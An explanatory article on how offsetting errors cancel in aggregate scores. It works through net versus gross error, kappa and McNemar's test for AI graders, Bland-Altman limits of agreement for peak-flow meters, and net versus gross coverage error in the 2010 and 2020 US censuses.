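# How aggregate accuracy metrics can hide offsetting errors in AI evaluations

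## How errors in opposite directions cancel in an average

Offsetting errors are mistakes of opposite sign that cancel in a sum or average. In AI evaluations, they can leave the overall score almost exactly right even when many of the individual judgements are wrong. Medical researchers and census-takers encountered the problem decades before language models existed, and much of its vocabulary comes from them.

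An AI evaluation is made up of items, which may be questions, attempts at programming tasks, graded responses or, where a language model stands in for people in a survey, simulated respondents. A grader marks each item as a pass or a fail, or gives it a score. The grader may be an answer key, a suite of software tests, a person or a second language model. The accuracy score is the number of passes divided by the number of items. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that when a language model is the grader, its mistakes generally make the raw score differ from the true accuracy.

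To check whether the grader was right, evaluators need to compare its score with a reference judgement, a more trusted verdict on the same item, often from a human expert or a more thorough test. The reference judgement can also be wrong. The US Census Bureau's *Content Reinterview Survey* compared answers from the 1990 census with those the same households gave in a second, more probing interview. The Bureau warned that the second interview was in most cases only an improved measurement, so the comparison would understate the bias in the census. Evaluators also need a record of every item, response and score. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), every benchmark run produces this record, but evaluators routinely discard it once they have the aggregate.

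### Net and gross error

With both sets of verdicts in hand, each item falls into one of four cells.

| | Reference: pass | Reference: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader: pass** | a (both pass) | b (false pass) |
| **Grader: fail** | c (false fail) | d (both fail) |

Write n for the total number of items. The grader's pass rate is (a + b)/n and the reference's is (a + c)/n. Subtract one from the other and a drops out, which leaves (b − c)/n. This is the net error, positive when the score is too high. The gross error is (b + c)/n, the share of all verdicts that are wrong. Since b and c are counts and cannot be negative, the size of the net error never exceeds the gross error, and the two are equal only when one of the cells b and c is empty. The gap between them has an exact size too:

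b + c = |b − c| + 2 × (the smaller of b and c)

The last term counts the errors that cancelled. *Death to Kappa* (Pontius and Millones, 2011) recommends reporting these two parts separately for maps, calling the net part quantity disagreement and the cancelled part allocation disagreement.

The Census Bureau calls these two fractions the net and gross difference rates, though its table swaps the letters b and c. Demographers use them to answer different questions. In a guide to census quality, the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2024) writes that neither is the "correct" definition of accuracy.

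Take 100 items on which the errors balance:

| | Reference: pass | Reference: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader: pass** | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| **Grader: fail** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The grader reports a pass rate of 70%, which matches the true rate, but 20 of its 100 verdicts are wrong. It passed 10 of the 30 items that should have failed and failed 10 of the 70 that should have passed, so the errors cancel in the average.

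A real grader's errors can nearly cancel. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, studied language models that recommend films, local businesses and toys, some of which do not exist. A second language model, acting as grader, decided whether each recommended title was in the catalogue. Compared with 201 human judgements, the grader made 8 false passes and 16 false fails, a gross error of 12% and a net error of −4%. The grader was least reliable on the Amazon toy catalogue, where its net error was also smallest. It got 17 of the 78 toy titles wrong, which works out at 8 false passes and 9 false fails, so the gross error was 22% but the net error was only −1.3%.

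Errors usually cancel only partly, because graders tend to make more errors in one direction than the other. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as graders, found that roughly 60–65% of the errors of its three best graders were false passes. At that ratio, most of the error cancels in the average score, leaving a net error of 20–30% of the total.

Cancellation is harmless when only the total matters. Pontius, in *Best Practices for Classification Accuracy Metrics*, calls a map whose errors balance "perfect" for estimating how much land falls in a class. But the errors still cause harm if someone acts on the individual verdicts, for example by keeping the answers that passed and discarding the rest.

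### How little two scores reveal

The same table can also compare two models, or one model under two conditions. The new model goes in the rows and the old one in the columns. Cell b holds the gains, items that only the new model passes, and cell c holds the losses, items that only the old one passes. The net change is gains minus losses, and the gross change is gains plus losses, both as shares of all items. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from compression, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A model scores 75% both before and after compression, but 15% of the questions have gone from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. The net change is therefore zero, while the gross change is 30%.

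How large can the gross change be, if all anyone knows is the two scores? Call the pass rates p and q, and let s be the share of items that both models pass. One model alone passes p − s of the items and the other alone passes q − s, so the results differ on p + q − 2s. Two limits on s settle the matter:

- The shared passes cannot outnumber the passes of the weaker model, so s is at most the smaller of p and q. Putting this value in gives the least possible disagreement, |p − q|.
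- The two sets of passes have to fit into 100% of the items, so s is at least p + q − 1, and it is never below zero. Putting this in gives the greatest possible disagreement, the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q.

If two models both score 80%, the share of items that one gets right and the other gets wrong can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 40%. It is 0% if they fail the same fifth of the items and 40% if they fail two separate fifths. The range is 0% to 80% for two scores of 60% and only 0% to 10% for two scores of 95%, so high scores limit how much the models can disagree. The same bounds apply to a grader and a reference judgement, with p and q as the pass rates each assigns.

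The accuracies of two AI readers also don't determine how often both make the same mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes two readers checking false claims, one wrong on 10% of them and the other on 5%. Both are wrong on 0.5% of the claims if their errors are independent, but on 5%, ten times as many, if the better reader errs only where the worse one does.

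### Why common summaries miss it

Evaluators often defend a grader by showing that its average scores for a set of models correlate with human averages. Suppose human experts pass 50%, 60% and 70% of the answers of three models, and the grader makes equal numbers of false passes and false fails on each model. Its averages are also 50%, 60% and 70%. The correlation is 1 whether the grader got 2% or 40% of the items wrong, because the errors cancel in the averages used to compute it. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee a small net error. A grader that adds ten points to every model's average preserves the ranking, and Ravikumar points out that preserving the ranking doesn't constrain the rate that the grader reports.

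In *EuroExec* (2026), for example, a test of models on executive decisions, an AI grader correlated better with the human evaluators than they did with each other. But it over-rated the best models and under-rated the worst, which widened the spread of scores and raised the correlation. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 AI graders. Of these, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of the 36 also passed a check based on Cohen's kappa, which measures item-by-item agreement. For measurements on a continuous scale, such as lung function readings, the counterpart to kappa is the limits of agreement, the range expected to contain about 95% of the differences between two measurements of the same item.

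McNemar's test does use matched items, and it is the standard significance test for two sets of pass/fail results on the same items. Quinn McNemar introduced it in 1947. The statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 counts as significant at the usual 5% level. The numerator contains only the difference between b and c. When b equals c the statistic is zero, whether there are two disagreements or two thousand. For Ravikumar's Amazon titles, with 8 false passes and 9 false fails, it comes to 1/17, or about 0.06. This is the right answer to the question for which McNemar designed the test, namely whether one set of results is systematically higher than the other. The mistake is to read "no significant difference" as "the same results".

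Raw percent agreement, (a + d)/n, is one minus the gross error, so offsetting errors do not cancel in it. But it has no baseline for the agreement expected from the observers' accuracies alone. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two observers who are each right 95% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will agree on 90.5% of items. Agreement of 90% is high, but in this case it mostly reflects the two accuracies.

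Cohen's kappa supplies the baseline. Let p_o be the observed agreement, and let p_e be the agreement that two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same pass rates would reach by chance. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

*HumanVQA* (2026), which applies the formula to the right and wrong answers of models and people, describes the scale as 1 for identical patterns of error, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for less agreement than chance would give. In the table of 100 items above, p_o is 0.80 and p_e is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so kappa is 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52. If the table is instead a = 80, b = 10, c = 10 and d = 0, the score is again exact, at 90%, and raw agreement is again 80%, but p_e rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to −0.11. This grader passed all ten items that should have failed, and neither its score nor its raw agreement shows this.

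The Census Bureau's index of inconsistency divides the gross difference rate by the disagreement expected by chance, which is algebraically equal to 1 − κ. The Bureau treats an index below 20% as a minor problem and one above 50% as a sign that the answers are unreliable. The index is 48% for the 100-item table and 25% for Ravikumar's grader, which has a kappa of 0.747.

Kappa has faults too. It mixes the net and the cancelled error, and its maximum falls when pass rates differ. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives a ceiling of (1 − g)²/(1 + g²) for two records whose accuracies differ by g, or about 0.62 for a gap of 20 points. Kappa is also undefined when both records are perfect, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) advises reading it only alongside the two accuracies. Pontius, who once endorsed several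 versions of kappa, now tells people not to use it at all. His favourite counterexample compares two maps of 16 cells. The map with 14 wrong cells, all in the same direction, has a kappa of 0.01, while the map with two wrong cells, one in each direction, has a kappa of −0.07, so kappa ranks the far worse map higher. Abandoning kappa seems too strong, given how much it adds to raw agreement in the 90% example, but it should be reported with all four counts, a, b, c and d. Readers can use them to calculate the score, the net and gross error, and kappa itself.

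### Chance variation and subgroup differences

Two other things produce a steady average over unsteady parts, and people easily mistake them for offsetting errors.

Repeat variation is how much a result on one item changes between runs when only chance differs. The Census Bureau, in its evaluation of the 2010 census, isolated the same kind of random variation in people's answers to one question over independent repetitions of the survey. Language models often pick their words partly at random, so a model may pass an item in one run and fail it in the next. If it passes a given item with probability r, two runs disagree on that item with probability 2r(1 − r). If 80 of 100 items always come out the same way and the other 20 are coin flips, two runs of the same model will differ on about ten items, about five in each direction. That is a gross change of 10% with a net change near zero. A gross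 change between two different models is therefore hard to interpret without measuring the gross change between two runs of the same model.

Pooling can also hide a difference between subgroups. A model that scores 95% on one half of a benchmark and 45% on the other has an overall score of 70%, which describes neither half well. Every answer may have been graded correctly, in which case there are no errors to cancel. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) measured how evenly 36 models performed across the subject areas of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Where performance was uneven, reducing the share of over-represented areas changed overall accuracy substantially, while scores on the more even benchmarks stayed comparatively stable.

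The two problems can also occur together. If a grader is lenient on mathematics and strict on law, its false passes will be in mathematics and its false fails in law, and comparing the pass rate with the reference for each subject will expose both. Ravikumar's toy titles were a harder case because the false passes and false fails occurred within a single catalogue. Breaking the results down by catalogue could not separate them, and only comparing individual items revealed them.

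## Two peak-flow meters that agree on average but not on individuals

Peak expiratory flow is the fastest rate at which a person can blow air out of the lungs, in litres per minute (l/min). In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) compared two instruments that measure it. They had 17 people, colleagues and relatives of Bland's, blow twice into a large Wright meter and twice into a mini Wright meter, in random order, and used the first reading from each. The large meter averaged 450.4 l/min and the mini meter 452.5, and the two sets of readings had a correlation of 0.94. Bland and Altman collected the data to demonstrate a statistical method, and they warned that the readings are not evidence of how well the two models of meter compare.

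### From 17 differences to the limits of agreement

The method starts with each person's reading on the large meter minus the same person's reading on the mini meter:

−18, −35, −4, 6, −24, −43, 49, 62, −8, −12, −15, 30, 7, 1, −81, 73, −24

The ten negative differences add up to −264 and the seven positive ones to 228. Their total of −36, divided by 17, gives a mean difference, or bias, of −2.1 l/min. The mean absolute difference is 28.9 l/min, nearly 14 times as large. This is the same pattern of small net error and large gross error, but in continuous data.

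The next step is the standard deviation of the differences. Subtract the mean from each difference, square the results and add them up, which gives about 24,044. Divide by 16 (one less than the number of people) and take the square root, which gives 38.8 l/min. If the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie within two standard deviations of their mean, so the limits of agreement are

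−2.1 − 2 × 38.8 = −79.7 l/min and −2.1 + 2 × 38.8 = 75.5 l/min

Using the exact multiplier, 1.96, and no intermediate rounding, Chatfield, Cole and colleagues (2024), in *blandaltman*, got −78.1 to 73.9 l/min from the same data. Either way, the mini meter may read from about 80 l/min above the large meter to about 75 below it. Bland and Altman judged this unacceptable for clinical use.

Limits estimated from 17 people are uncertain. The standard error of the bias is 38.8/√17, or 9.4, and multiplying it by 2.12, the t value for this sample size, gives a 95% confidence interval of −22.0 to 17.8. Each limit depends on the estimated standard deviation as well as the estimated mean, so its standard error is larger, about √(3 × 38.8²/17), or 16.3. The interval is therefore −114.3 to −45.1 for the lower limit and 40.9 to 110.1 for the upper limit. Even if the true limits are at the ends of these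 intervals closest to zero, the meters can differ by more than 40 l/min in either direction.

Bland and Altman compare this with a case of good agreement, between an oxygen saturation monitor and a pulse oximeter, then a new non-invasive technique. The mean difference was 0.42 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.70. Because that interval excludes zero, the oximeter has a detectable bias, unlike the peak-flow meters. But its limits of agreement were only −2.0 to 2.8 points, narrow enough for doctors to use it in place of the older monitor. Anyone who tested only the averages would have accepted the mini meter and rejected the oximeter.

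How narrow the limits need to be is a clinical question, not a statistical one. For peak flow, Bland and Altman thought a gap of 10 l/min would not affect patient care but a gap of 100 l/min probably would. They advised researchers to set the acceptable difference before the study, which helps in choosing the sample size and keeps researchers from deciding afterward that whatever limits they found are good enough.

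Blood-pressure devices have a preset standard of this kind. Taffé, Halfon and Halfon's *A new statistical methodology overcame the defects of the Bland & Altman method* describes a widely used American protocol that accepts a device only if its mean difference from the mercury standard is at most 5 mmHg and the standard deviation of the differences is at most 8 mmHg. Bland and Altman's *Comparing methods of measurement* (1995) compared 200 finger readings of blood pressure with ordinary arm readings. The mean difference was 4.3 mmHg and the standard deviation was 14.6 mmHg, so the limits of agreement were −24 to 33 mmHg. The finger device would meet the American criterion for mean difference but far exceed the maximum standard deviation.

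### Why a correlation of 0.94 is not agreement

A correlation coefficient measures how closely points cluster around any sloping straight line, but agreement requires them to lie on the line where both readings are equal. Bland and Altman give the example of a skinfold caliper, which measures a double layer of fat. The correlation between its readings and half those readings is 1, even though one number is always twice the other.

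Correlation also depends on who is in the sample. Among the people whose peak flow was below 500 l/min the correlation was 0.88, and among the rest it was 0.90. Both are lower than the overall 0.94, yet the meters can't agree worse in each half of the range than they do in the whole. The reason is in the algebra. If both sets of readings have the same standard deviation s, then

standard deviation of the differences = s × √(2(1 − r))

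The standard deviation of the flows, s, is about 115 l/min and the correlation between the meters, r, is 0.943, so the standard deviation of the differences between meters is about 39 l/min. In a sample with twice the spread of flows and the same differences between meters, r would rise to about 0.986, but the limits of agreement would stay the same.

A statistically significant correlation doesn't show that two instruments agree, since we should expect instruments built to measure the same thing to be correlated. No value of r guarantees agreement either. In one study of newborns that Bland and Altman cite, two methods of estimating gestational age had a correlation of 0.85, but babies whom one method put at 35 weeks ranged from 34 to 39.5 weeks by the other. Altman had met the problem earlier in a study of leg measurements, where two observers' results had a correlation of 0.99 on the least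 reliable measurement (Bland and Altman, *Agreed Statistics*, 2012).

### The difference plot

The limits assume that the bias and the spread are the same for small and large measurements. To check this, Bland and Altman plot the difference between each person's two readings against the average of the two, with horizontal lines at the mean difference and the two limits. In an ordinary scatter plot of one meter against the other, the points cluster along the diagonal, where differences of 80 l/min are easy to overlook.

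Many users have wanted to put the established method on the horizontal axis because they consider it closer to the truth. The 1995 paper explains why this misleads. If chance pushes a standard reading up, it also pushes the difference (test minus standard) down, so the plot slopes downwards even when nothing is wrong. If the two methods have equal variances and a correlation of ρ, the spurious correlation is −√((1 − ρ)/2), or −0.29 for the blood-pressure data, where ρ is 0.83. In those 200 people, the observed correlation of the difference was −0.14 with the arm reading, +0.44 with the finger reading and +0.17 with their average, so the apparent trend falls or rises depending on which is on the horizontal axis.

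The assumptions most often fail because the differences spread out as the measurements get larger. If the differences are roughly proportional to the size of the measurement, analysts can take logarithms, compute the limits and convert them back into ratios. Bland and Altman did this for two ultrasound methods of measuring how fast the heart muscle shortens. The limits on the log scale were −0.098 and 0.106, which convert to 0.80 and 1.27, so one measurement will usually be between 20% below and 27% above the other. Where logarithms don't work, a regression can let the limits slope or fan out across the plot, and Chatfield and colleagues' software draws them this way by default.

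### Repeatability sets a ceiling

Each instrument's random variation limits how closely the two can agree. Because each person blew twice into each meter, Bland and Altman could measure that variation. For each meter, they took the differences between first and second readings and doubled their standard deviation. The result, called the repeatability coefficient, was 43.2 l/min for the large meter and 56.4 l/min for the mini. One person's reading on the mini meter went from 364 to 460 l/min.

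We can also use these numbers to estimate how much of the disagreement is chance. The difference between two readings on one meter contains that meter's random error twice, so the error variance of a single reading is half the variance of the differences, or about 233 for the large meter and 398 for the mini. These sum to 631, so random error alone should give differences between the meters a standard deviation of about 25 l/min, which makes limits of agreement of at least roughly ±50 l/min unavoidable with single readings. The observed standard deviation was 38.8 l/min, so more than half of the variance came from something else, such as one meter consistently reading higher for some people and lower for others. Averaging repeated readings reduces only the random part.

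### Which meter is wrong?

The main objection to the method is that it measures only the gap between two instruments, not the error of either one. For the person who scored 178 on one meter and 259 on the other, the difference is 81 l/min whichever meter was wrong. Taffé, Halfon and Halfon argue that a validation study must therefore take several readings per person with at least one of the instruments. With repeated readings, researchers can tell which instrument is noisier, here the mini meter, but not which is biased, because an instrument can give the same wrong reading every time.

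Errors-in-variables regression, also called Deming regression, goes further by fitting a line between the two instruments. Ordinary regression treats the horizontal variable as exact, and random error in that variable flattens the fitted slope. Deming regression assumes that each person has an unknown true value μ, that the reference reads μ plus random error, and that the new instrument reads α + βμ plus random error. The intercept α is a constant bias, and a slope β other than 1 is a bias that changes with size. With δ for the new instrument's error variance divided by the reference's, and s_xx, s_yy and s_xy for the variances and covariance of the reference (x) and new (y) readings, the slope is

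β = [s_yy − δs_xx + √((s_yy − δs_xx)² + 4δs_xy²)] / (2s_xy)

The repeated peak-flow readings give a δ of about 1.7. With the large meter as reference, the slope is 0.96 and the intercept is 22 l/min, so the mini meter would read about 11 l/min too high at a true flow of 250 l/min and 7 l/min too low at 650 l/min. Ordinary regression gives a slope of 0.92. With 17 people, neither slope is distinguishable from 1.

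Deming regression requires a value for δ, which has to come from repeated readings or an outside study. Hawkins and Kraker (2025) warn in *Precision Profile Weighted Deming Regression for Methods Comparison* that both sources can miss real variation. In their comparison of two vitamin D tests, the scatter around the line was 2.5 times what earlier precision studies implied. Deming regression also assumes that the reference is unbiased, so it can estimate how far the new instrument departs from the reference, but not whether the reference is right.

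Some critics want to abandon the difference plot. Hopkins (2004), in *Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses*, used simulation to show that the plot can display a trend between two unbiased measures if one has more random error than the other. A later reply, *Bland-Altman methods for comparing methods of measurement and response to criticisms*, objected that Hopkins had applied the plot to a different question and had used ordinary regression on a predictor that contains error.

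The plot can also miss a real trend. In *The Bland-Altman method should not be used*, Taffé, Zuppinger and colleagues (2022) simulated an instrument that read slightly high at the bottom of its range and 5.5 units low at the top, and compared it with a nearly exact reference. The difference plot showed a flat bias of about −2.2, but regression on the reference recovered the trend. Their advice against the method is sensible when the reference has almost no random error, which they define as a true variance at least 100 times the error variance. When both instruments are noisy, the average of their readings is still the better horizontal axis.

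### AI graders that score on a scale

The same arithmetic applies when a language model and a person both score responses from 1 to 10. Suppose the model's scores average 0.1 points higher than the person's and the standard deviation of the differences is 1.5. The limits of agreement are 0.1 ± 1.96 × 1.5, or about −2.8 to 3.0. Over 500 responses, the model's average would be a good substitute for the person's, but if the person gave a particular response a 6, the model could plausibly have given it anything from 3 to 9.

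*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.69 between AI graders and human experts across 13 studies that reported it. The preprint *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) also gives the mean and standard deviation of the differences between AI graders, which is unusual. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek v3.2 had a correlation of 0.820 and a mean difference of only 0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.120, so their limits of agreement are −0.23 to 0.24. DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had a higher correlation, 0.895, but a mean difference of −0.122. Their standard deviation was 0.090, so their limits are −0.30 to 0.05. Like the oximeter, the second pair has a constant bias, and once that is subtracted, its graders agree more closely than those in the first pair, which has almost no bias.

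AI essay grading can show the same pattern as the peak-flow meters. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models score 1,000 school essays from 1 to 6. Kimi-K2.6's scores differed from the human scores by an average of −0.01 points, but they matched on only 45% of the essays and were off by two or more points on 6.8%. These shares imply that the standard deviation of the differences is at least 0.87, so the limits of agreement are ±1.7 points or wider.

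The errors also broke the assumption of constant bias, because every model squeezed its scores towards the middle. On average, the models gave 2.15 to essays that people scored 1, and 4.00 to essays that people scored 6. Some of this is the artefact from the 1995 paper, because the comparison sorts essays by human scores, which contain chance error. But the typical model's scores had only 0.62 times the spread of the human scores, and rater noise is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Taking logarithms won't fix this, because the bias changes from positive to negative along the scale. Rangel and Davalos instead used 100 human-scored essays to remap the scores, and found that combining three models' scores with essay length raised agreement to roughly the level between two human raters.

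*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) applies limits of agreement to exam marking. Claude Opus 4.6 marked handwritten computer graphics exams out of 20, and AlGhamdi, who taught the course, marked 20 of the same papers. The correlation was 0.97. The model gave 0.68 marks more on average, with limits from 0.66 marks below the human total to 2.01 above it. Errors on individual questions can also cancel within an exam total. The average absolute differences on the questions add up to about 2.8 marks per paper, but the average absolute difference between totals was only 0.85, so roughly 70% of the disagreement over questions cancelled out in the totals.

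The repeatability ceiling suggests that these limits are optimistic. AlGhamdi had the model mark 15 other papers twice, a week apart, and the published figures imply that the differences between the two runs had a standard deviation of about 1.0 mark. If the model varies that much, its differences from a perfectly consistent human grader should have a standard deviation of about 0.7. The reported figure was 0.68, which leaves no room for inconsistency in the human marks. The samples are small enough that this could be chance. But AlGhamdi also reviewed the disagreements before computing the statistics, raising eight human marks to match the model's and overriding seven of the model's marks. Both changes bring the two sets of marks closer together.

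### The same calculation for pass/fail items

Limits of agreement are little use for pass/fail items, where the difference between grader and reference can take only three values. The standard deviation behind them, however, connects directly to the two-by-two table. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and subtract the reference judgement from the grader's verdict. A false pass gives +1, a false fail gives −1 and a correct verdict gives 0. With b false passes and c false fails among n items:

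- The mean of the differences is (b − c)/n, the net error.
- Squaring turns every +1 and −1 into 1, so the mean of the squared differences is (b + c)/n, the gross error.

A variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean, so

variance of the differences = gross error − (net error)²

(Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, as in the peak-flow example, makes the variance slightly larger.) For the earlier table of 100 items with ten errors in each direction, the variance is 0.20 − 0² = 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.45. When the net error is small, its square is negligible, so the variance nearly equals the gross error. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used a language model to sort 12,100 English-test essays into low, medium and high bands. The model placed 1,285 too high and 1,402 too low, a net error of −1.0% and a gross error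 of 22.2%. Only two essays were off by more than one band, so the identity holds almost exactly and the variance is 0.22.

It also follows from the identity that the standard error of the net error is √((gross error − net error²)/n). In the 100-item table that is 4.5 percentage points, so if the measured net error is zero, the true one could still be almost 9 points in either direction. If the gross error had been 2%, the standard error would have been 1.4 points. McNemar's statistic is the squared net error divided by gross error/n, which is the variance of the net error when its true value is zero. It therefore tests whether the average difference is zero, as does the confidence interval of −22.0 to 17.8 around the peak-flow bias, but it doesn't show how widely individual differences vary, as the limits of −79.7 and 75.5 do.

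## The US census: millions of errors behind a nearly exact total

In 2010 the US Census Bureau counted 300,703,000 people living in households. It then used a separate survey to estimate the true number, which came to 300,667,000. The count was too high by 36,000 people, or 0.01%. Mule (2012), in *2010 Census Coverage Measurement Estimation Report*, breaks both totals down, here in thousands:

| In the census count | | In the estimated population | |
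|---|---|---|---|
| Correct records | 284,668 | People with a correct record | 284,668 |
| Erroneous records | 10,042 | Omissions | 15,999 |
| Imputed records | 5,993 | | |
| **Total** | **300,703** | **Total** | **300,667** |

Of the erroneous records, 8.5 million were duplicates. The other 1.5 million included fictitious people, babies born after Census Day (April 1) and people who had died before it. For imputed records, the Bureau had no usable personal details and filled in every characteristic statistically. The erroneous and imputed records total 16,035,000 and the omissions 15,999,000, so they almost cancel, leaving a net overcount of 36,000.

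An erroneous record corresponds to a grader's false pass, and an omission to a false fail. The census has no equivalent of the items that both grader and reference fail, because nobody counts the people who were rightly left out. The Bureau can therefore calculate net and gross error for its count, but not kappa.

The 16 million omissions overstate how many people the census missed. The Bureau gets this figure by subtracting the correct records from the estimated population, and it never treats an imputed record as correct, because it can't check a record without a name. Suppose a family of four never answers the door, and a neighbour tells the census-taker that four people live there. The Bureau adds four imputed records, which makes the total right, but the family still counts as four omissions. Mule believes that most imputed records would have been correct if the Bureau had obtained names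 and details. For 4.8 million of the 6 million imputed records, the Bureau knew how many people lived at the address.

The gross error ranges from 6.7%, if every imputed record stands for a real person among the omissions, to 10.7%, if none does. In the first case, the census missed 10.0 million people and included 10.0 million erroneous records. The net error is 0.01% in both cases.

A net error this small was partly luck. The estimate had a standard error of 429,000 people, so the true net error could easily have been several hundred thousand in either direction.

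### A small national error and large group errors in 2020

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022) estimates that the census counted 782,000 too few people, a net error of −0.24%. The standard error was 0.25 percentage points, so the net error is not statistically different from zero. This net figure hides 18.8 million omissions, while 2.2% of the census records were erroneous and 3.4% were imputed.

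The number of erroneous records fell from 10.0 million in 2010 to 7.2 million in 2020, but the number of imputed records rose from 6.0 million to 10.9 million. Using the same bounds, the gross error in 2020 was between 4.7% and 11.4%. That range contains the whole 2010 range, so we can't tell from these figures which census had more individual errors.

The count of housing units avoids this ambiguity because the Bureau reports no imputed category for them. *2020 Census Coverage Results From the Post-Enumeration Survey* (Kennel, 2022) lists 4,397,000 housing units counted in error and 4,338,000 omitted, out of about 140 million. These errors nearly canceled, leaving a net error of 0.04% despite a gross error of 6.2%.

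The errors in the count of people did not cancel within each group:

| Group | Net error, 2010 | Net error, 2020 | Omissions, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | −1.54% | −4.99% | 10.5% |
| Black | −2.06% | −3.30% | 10.2% |
| Non-Hispanic White | +0.83% | +1.64% | 3.5% |
| Renters | −1.09% | −1.48% | 8.8% |
| Owners | +0.57% | +0.43% | 4.2% |

The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) lists the components of these rates. Erroneous records were about equally common among Hispanic people (2.0% of their records) and non-Hispanic White people (2.1%), but the census omitted Hispanic people three times as often as non-Hispanic White people. Extra records for White people therefore made up for missing records of Hispanic people in the national total, but they did not correct the counts for the places where the missing people lived.

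### Why a uniform undercount would be fairer

The government uses census counts to divide fixed totals, such as the seats in the House of Representatives and the money in many federal programmes. What matters then is each group's or state's share of the population. If a group has a net error of e_g and the whole population has a net error of e, then

measured share = true share × (1 + e_g) / (1 + e)

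A census that missed exactly 2% of every group would have a net error more than eight times as large as that of the 2020 census. Each group's share of the population would still be exact, because every count would shrink by the same proportion. The actual 2020 errors made the Hispanic share of the household population about 4.8% too small (0.9501/0.9976) and the non-Hispanic White share about 1.9% too large. For this reason, the National Academies argues that a nearly exact total with large differences in error between groups can be less equitable than a uniform undercount of 1–2%.

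The errors also varied by state. The Bureau found statistically significant overcounts in eight states, including Minnesota (+3.84%) and New York (+3.44%), and undercounts in six, including Florida (−3.48%) and Texas (−1.92%). It found none in 2010. The American Redistricting Project corrected the counts for these 14 states and recalculated the 2020 division of House seats. Florida would have received two more seats and Texas one more, while Colorado, Minnesota and Rhode Island would each have received one fewer.

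The National Academies urges caution about this exercise. The Bureau derived the state errors from a national statistical model instead of estimating each state directly, and some of the results are hard to explain. For example, Texas had a significant undercount and California did not, although each state's population is 39% Hispanic.

A state without a significant net error can still have millions of errors. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality points out that double counts and misses can balance within a state. In California, according to Kennel's figures, omissions were 5.3% of the estimated population, or about 2.0 million people, while erroneous and imputed records were 5.8% of the count, or about 2.2 million.

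Gross error also depends on the size of the area measured. In 2010 the census placed 948,000 people in the wrong state. Mule counts their records as correct in the national table, since these people belonged somewhere in the national count. At the state level, each misplaced person counts as two errors, an erroneous record in one state and an omission in another. Measuring smaller areas, from states to counties to blocks, therefore reveals more gross error in the same records, even though the national total doesn't change.

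### How the Post-Enumeration Survey works

The Bureau estimates the true population from the Post-Enumeration Survey, a much smaller count that it makes independently of the census. According to Kennel's *2020 Post-Enumeration Survey Overview*, the Bureau ran the first one in 1950, after a comparison with draft registrations had shown that the census was missing young men. The survey covers households but not people in dormitories, prisons or nursing homes, and it excludes remote parts of Alaska.

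Mulry, in *Summary of Accuracy and Coverage Evaluation for the U.S. Census 2000*, describes the procedure in detail:

1. **Sampling.** The Bureau draws a sample of small areas, each made up of one or more city blocks or their rural equivalent. In 2000 there were 11,303 of them.
2. **Listing.** Interviewers go through each area and write down every home. They don't see the census address list, and they can't do this work anywhere they worked on the census.
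3. **Interviewing.** They ask each household who lives there now and who lived there on Census Day. The people they find make up the population sample. The census records for the same areas make up the enumeration sample.
4. **Matching.** A computer pairs the easy cases between the two samples, and clerks work through the rest, comparing names, ages and other details. For some cases they also search the surrounding blocks, in case the census put a home in the wrong place.
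5. **Follow-up.** Where the records leave doubt, interviewers return with questions written for the case. They might ask whether someone had already moved out by Census Day.
6. **Classification.** Clerks mark each census record as correct, erroneous or unresolved. They mark each person in the population sample as a resident or not, and as matched to a census record or not. For cases that remain unresolved, the Bureau estimates a probability from similar cases.

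The Bureau needs the enumeration sample to find records that should not be in the census, such as duplicates, and the population sample to find people the census missed. Checking only the census records could not have found any of the omissions. The person-by-person matching is an early, very large example of item-level reconciliation.

### Estimating the people missed twice

The survey misses people too, including some the census also missed. Dual-system estimation accounts for them by using the overlap between the two lists. *CCM Estimation Methodology and Additional Results* (Mule, 2012) traces the method to capture–recapture work from 1896. Biologists use capture–recapture to estimate the number of fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what fraction of a second catch is marked.

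Each person falls into one of four cells:

| | In the survey | Not in the survey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correctly in the census** | M | known | C |
| **Not correctly in the census** | known | unknown | |
| **Total** | S | | N |

C is the number of correct census records, S is the number of people in the survey and M is the number of matches. N is the true population, which nobody knows because nobody can observe the bottom-right inner cell. If being in the census has no effect on the chance of being in the survey, the survey should find the same fraction of the people in the census as of the whole population:

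M / C = S / N

and therefore

N = (C × S) / M

Suppose a neighbourhood has 1,000 census records, of which 950 are correct and 50 are duplicates. The survey finds 900 people, and 855 of them match a correct census record. The survey therefore found 90% of the 950 people correctly counted in the census, so its 900 people should be 90% of everyone. The estimated population is 950 × 900 / 855 = 1,000.

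| | In the survey | Not in the survey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
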